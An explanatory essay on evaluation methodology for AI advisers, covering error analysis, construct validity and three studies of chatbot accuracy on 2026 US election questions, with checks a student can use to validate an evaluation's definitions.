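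In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar call error analysis "the most important activity in evals" and report spending 60% to 80% of their development time on error analysis and evaluation together. In error analysis, a domain expert reads the model's replies, notes whatever seems wrong, sorts the notes into kinds of failure and counts them. Husain and Shankar don't call this the hardest step, and the time it takes doesn't show that it is difficult. But they object to writing a detailed rubric first, because reviewers who are ticking off criteria overlook problems that the rubric doesn't mention. People also change their minds about what a good answer is as they read, which Husain and Shankar call "criteria drift". In their example, a customer-service model passes refund requests to a person, as company policy requires, and only somebody reading the conversations notices how frustrating this is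 for customers.

Producing reference answers may be the hardest step because experts often disagree. *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes how Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI models, developed criteria with specialists in intelligence, journalism and foreign policy. Some of them applied the same criteria in good faith and reached different conclusions, so the company revised the criteria and tried again. HealthBench's physicians also disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

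The best argument for the last candidate is the Oxford trial, in which models did much better alone than the people who used them.

### Which mistakes stay hidden?

For planning an evaluation, it is more useful to define the hardest step as the one where later steps are least likely to expose a mistake than as the slowest or most expensive one, because the student may publish a mistake that nobody notices. A trial with real people is usually the slowest or most expensive step, but the student will notice the expense without help.

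Suppose another student decides that good advice for urgent patients is advice that "recommends seeing a doctor". This student sends 100 urgent prompts to each of two models, with these invented results:

| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to get care today | 60 | 80 |
| Recommends a doctor, but later or only if things get worse | 35 | 8 |
| Doesn't recommend a doctor | 5 | 12 |
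| **Passes if good advice "recommends seeing a doctor"** | 95 | 88 |
| **Passes if good advice "recommends care today"** | 60 | 80 |

The looser definition ranks the wrong model first, and the rest of the evaluation can go perfectly without revealing the error. Clinicians will agree that all these patients need a doctor, and graders will seldom disagree about whether a reply recommends one. Adding patients will only make the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

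Husain and Shankar could object that reading the replies would expose the problem. Anyone who read 20 of Model D's replies would probably notice that many let urgent patients wait, which is partly why the student runs a pilot. But readers will notice a bad definition only if it conflicts with their own idea of good advice. A clinician who reads every message to the end may see nothing wrong with a warning in the last line, even though the woman with the sore calf stopped reading before she reached it.

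The main risk in error analysis is missing a kind of failure. If a failure occurs in 2% of replies, someone who reads 30 of them has a 55% chance of never seeing it, and someone who reads 100 has a 13% chance. People may still find it in later steps, when more samples are labeled and outsiders can read the published replies, but only if the prompts provoke it.

Wrong reference answers are usually easier to catch. The student may notice that two clinicians disagree about a patient, or that all three models "fail" the same one, and can then check that case. A wrong reference answer is more dangerous when the models make the same mistake. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), asked six models whether Pennsylvania would tell voters about a mistake on a postal ballot. In at least one of two languages, every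 model wrongly said that a missing or incorrect date could by itself invalidate the ballot, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. An evaluator who relied on old guidance would have marked these answers correct and, seeing high scores, would have had no reason to check the reference answer.

The study of outcomes is the last step, so no later step can reveal a mistake in it. But most evaluators skip it, and readers can see that it is missing. A study of outcomes also needs a definition, since the Oxford researchers had to decide which course of action was right for each patient. Its great advantage is that it can expose a bad definition at an earlier step, as it would if many of Model D's users waited until Monday despite its score of 95%.

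Definition is therefore the hardest step by this test, largely because the kind of study that could best expose a bad definition is expensive and rare. Three studies of chatbots' answers about the 2026 US elections suggest that a bad definition is also not easy to avoid, which doesn't follow from its being well hidden.

### Three studies of election answers

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes the company's test of how chatbots handle the news. The other two studies are by ISD and the States United Democracy Center. The States United study also measured how often chatbots directed voters to official websites.

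| | Forum AI | States United | De la Fuente and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 3,136 on news and public affairs, some about elections | Common voter questions, such as how to register and who is running | 15 voter questions and five loaded questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish |
| Systems | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok | ChatGPT, Google AI | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark |
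| Failure | A factual error, a partisan lean or a bad source | A false claim, with missing information counted separately | An inaccurate, outdated or incomplete answer |
| Graders | The company's AI judges, adjusted to match experts | Researchers using official websites | Seven analysts, after a model had flagged possible faults |
| Headline result | 90% of election answers failed | No answer in the second round contained a false claim | 29% of English answers to voter questions failed |

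The headline failure rates run from 0% to 90%, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

States United's first round, in autumn 2025, found false claims in 6.9% of Google AI's replies and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. The second, in early 2026, found none. The models may well have improved, but the second round covered three states instead of six and asked a wider range of questions. Partway through, Google also began answering election questions with only a list of links. At least 79 of the second round's 402 replies were such lists, which can hardly contain a false claim.

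True answers could still leave a voter badly informed. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out declared candidates 88.9% of the time. States United recorded those answers as accurate but incomplete. If it had counted a missing candidate as an error, the headline result would have been much worse.

De la Fuente and colleagues did count missing information as a failure. Of the English answers to voter questions, 16% were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. They conclude that 12% could have misled people in ways that affected their ability to vote, counting only the outdated and inaccurate answers. But their coding rules define an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a voter being turned away. By that definition, the figure should be about 29%. Some of the missing details were minor, so the true share is probably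 between 12% and 29%, but more data would not show where in that range it falls.

The choice of prompts mattered too. The models gave accurate and complete answers 71% of the time in English but only 55% of the time in Spanish, and omissions accounted for about 64% of the difference. An English-only study would have missed this gap. Direct questions could also make the models look better informed than they were. Utah asks postal voters for four identification digits but still counts a ballot without them if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 replies mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about postal voting, only 4 of 36 replies explained the rule.

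News tests show similar effects. According to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, Forum AI found factual errors in 26% of answers to "evergreen" prompts and 44% of answers about breaking news, so changing the mix of prompts would change the overall score. In Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, many of the six chatbots correctly answered more than 90% of multiple-choice questions about same-day news.

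When the studies measure something similar, their results are much closer. Across all topics, Forum AI found a factual error in 9% of ChatGPT's answers, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. In ISD's test, 11% of GPT-5.5's English answers, 16% of Gemini's, 34% of Grok's and 36% of Claude's weren't both accurate and complete. The two rankings differ only in the order of Claude and Grok. With four models, two unrelated rankings would match at least this well one time in six, so this is encouraging but modest evidence that both studies measured accuracy. IFPG's 13.9% error rate for voting logistics, reported by Bot Mutiny, is also far below 90%.

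### How three checks produce a 90% failure rate

The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers in Forum AI's study contained a factual error, so about 64% passed the accuracy check. Suppose that 40% passed the neutrality check and 40% the sourcing check (both figures are invented). If passing one check has no bearing on passing another, the share that passes all three is

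0.64 × 0.40 × 0.40 ≈ 0.10

and 90% of answers fail. No single check failed more than 60% of them.

The checks may not be independent. With the same three pass rates, anywhere from 0% to 40% of answers could pass all three, depending on how much the failures overlap. Working backwards from the 90% failure rate is even less informative. Factual errors account for at most 36 points, so biased or badly sourced answers must make up at least 54% of the total. Most answers could have been biased, or none could have been, with nearly all the other failures due to bad sourcing.

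The 90% failure rate for election answers is surprising given Forum AI's overall figures. Across all topics, about 30% of answers had a factual error, almost a quarter failed on neutrality and about 15% cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. Even if no answer had more than one of these faults, only about 70% would fail. Forum AI's announcement doesn't give separate election rates for neutrality and sourcing, but either the election answers were much worse than average on at least one of them, or the 90% relies on a stricter standard for sources than the announcement describes.

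Combining checks also compounds the grader's mistakes. Forum AI's judges reached 86% agreement with its experts. As an illustration, if each of three checks independently failed 14% of good answers, a flawless answer would pass all three only 64% of the time (0.86³). The real rate may differ, because 86% agreement doesn't necessarily mean that 14% of good answers fail. The company's *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) presents validation results for neutrality and source quality but describes the accuracy judge as at an earlier stage of validation. The 36% figure comes from the accuracy judge, which has the least published support of the three.

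A joint standard can still be reasonable, because a voter needs an answer that is both true and fair, and one serious fault can spoil it. Making sourcing an equal part of that standard is harder to defend. When asked what form of government the United States has, Claude cited *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper. That is a strange source, but the answer could still have been correct. *NewsBench* (2026), the benchmark's research paper, found that Claude had the highest average score for sources despite its many factual errors, and recommends measuring sourcing and accuracy separately.

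Few readers will separate the combined figure into its parts. *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter article about the results, describes the tools in its headline as "wrong 90% of the time", but only 36% of answers had something wrong in them. One of Forum AI's own experts wrote the article, so people who know the study well can also confuse the two figures.

### Construct validity

The underlying problem in these examples is construct validity, or whether a score measures what it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing. Nobody can observe a trait such as anxiety directly, so psychologists collect several kinds of evidence that a questionnaire measures it. Nobody can observe the quality of advice directly either, and the student can look for the same kinds of evidence.

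| Kind of validity | What it means | How the student can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The test looks like a sensible measure of the property | Show a nurse ten prompts and the scoring rule |
| Content | The test covers the important parts of the property | Make sure the urgent cases aren't nearly all chest pain |
| Predictive | Scores predict later results | See what people do after reading the replies |
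| Convergent | Scores agree with other measures of the same property | Score the models by a second method |
| Discriminant | Scores don't simply track a different property | See whether the longest replies always win |

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that evaluators often collect little of this evidence. Twenty-nine experts examined benchmarks published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 35.2% of the papers compared the benchmark with others of its kind, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. A bad definition could therefore go unchallenged in most of these benchmarks. The review covers only conference papers, not tests that companies publish themselves.

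Judging whether someone else's definition is sound is evidently difficult too, even for experts with a shared codebook. Two reviewers independently coded each of 46 papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged a kappa of 0.524. This version of kappa assumes that chance would spread answers evenly across the options, so for a yes-or-no question, 0.524 corresponds to agreement on about 76% of papers.

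In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test convergent and discriminant validity. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank the models in a similar order. But the rankings from safety benchmarks with the same label often had little in common. BBQ, a popular bias test, produced rankings closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. In a typical BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't tell us. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

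Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, because "bias" may cover several properties and two good tests could each measure a different one. But a developer who reports only a BBQ accuracy score may be presenting an improvement in reasoning as an improvement in fairness.

### Three checks for a student

The first check is whether two experts can apply the definition independently. The student repeats the pilot's double labelling with two clinicians and publishes the agreement rate. De la Fuente and colleagues had analysts review 300 responses a second time, but do not give an agreement rate in their account of their methods. This check can show that a definition is clear but not that it is right. For example, two clinicians would agree almost perfectly about whether a reply "recommends seeing a doctor", even if that were the wrong definition to use.

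The second check can catch that mistake. The student builds a deliberately bad adviser and confirms that it scores badly. For example, the student could tell an open-weight model to sound caring, explain the symptoms at length, recommend rest and end every reply with "see a doctor if you're worried". The replies then go through the whole evaluation, including the grader. Nearly all the replies to urgent patients should count as under-triage under the student's specification. If the evaluation used the looser definition instead, this adviser would pass almost every time, and the student would know that something was wrong before testing any real models.

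A scripted adviser makes only the mistakes that the student thought of. *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* warns that invented defects tend to be too exaggerated or too subtle, and recommends collecting natural failures from smaller, less capable models. The student can use the scripted adviser to test the definition and a weak model to test whether the grader notices realistic errors. For voting questions, a model without web search can serve as the bad adviser. In ISD's study, only a third of the replies without citations were complete, probably because the models hadn't searched.

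Testing good human advisers is also useful. If clinicians write 20 replies with plenty of time and many of the replies fail, the standard is too strict or the grader is unreliable. A similar test with careful journalists would show how much of Forum AI's 90% they could avoid.

The third check is whether a second measure agrees. It should use a different method, because two tests can agree just because they share one. In Desai and colleagues' data, sharing a scoring format, such as multiple choice or a model grader, made two benchmarks' rankings more alike than measuring the same property did. Agreement from a second model grader with a slightly different prompt would therefore be weak evidence. The student could instead ask volunteers to read saved replies and write down when they would seek care, or ask clinicians which of two replies they would rather a relative received.

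With three models, two unrelated measures will produce the same ranking one time in six, so the student should also compare the measures patient by patient. If Model A's replies about the sore calf score well under the specification but most volunteers would still wait, the student should read those replies first. They may show that the scoring rule overlooks something, such as where the advice appears. They may also show that one measure captures what a model recommends and the other captures what a reader takes from it, in which case the student should report both under separate names.
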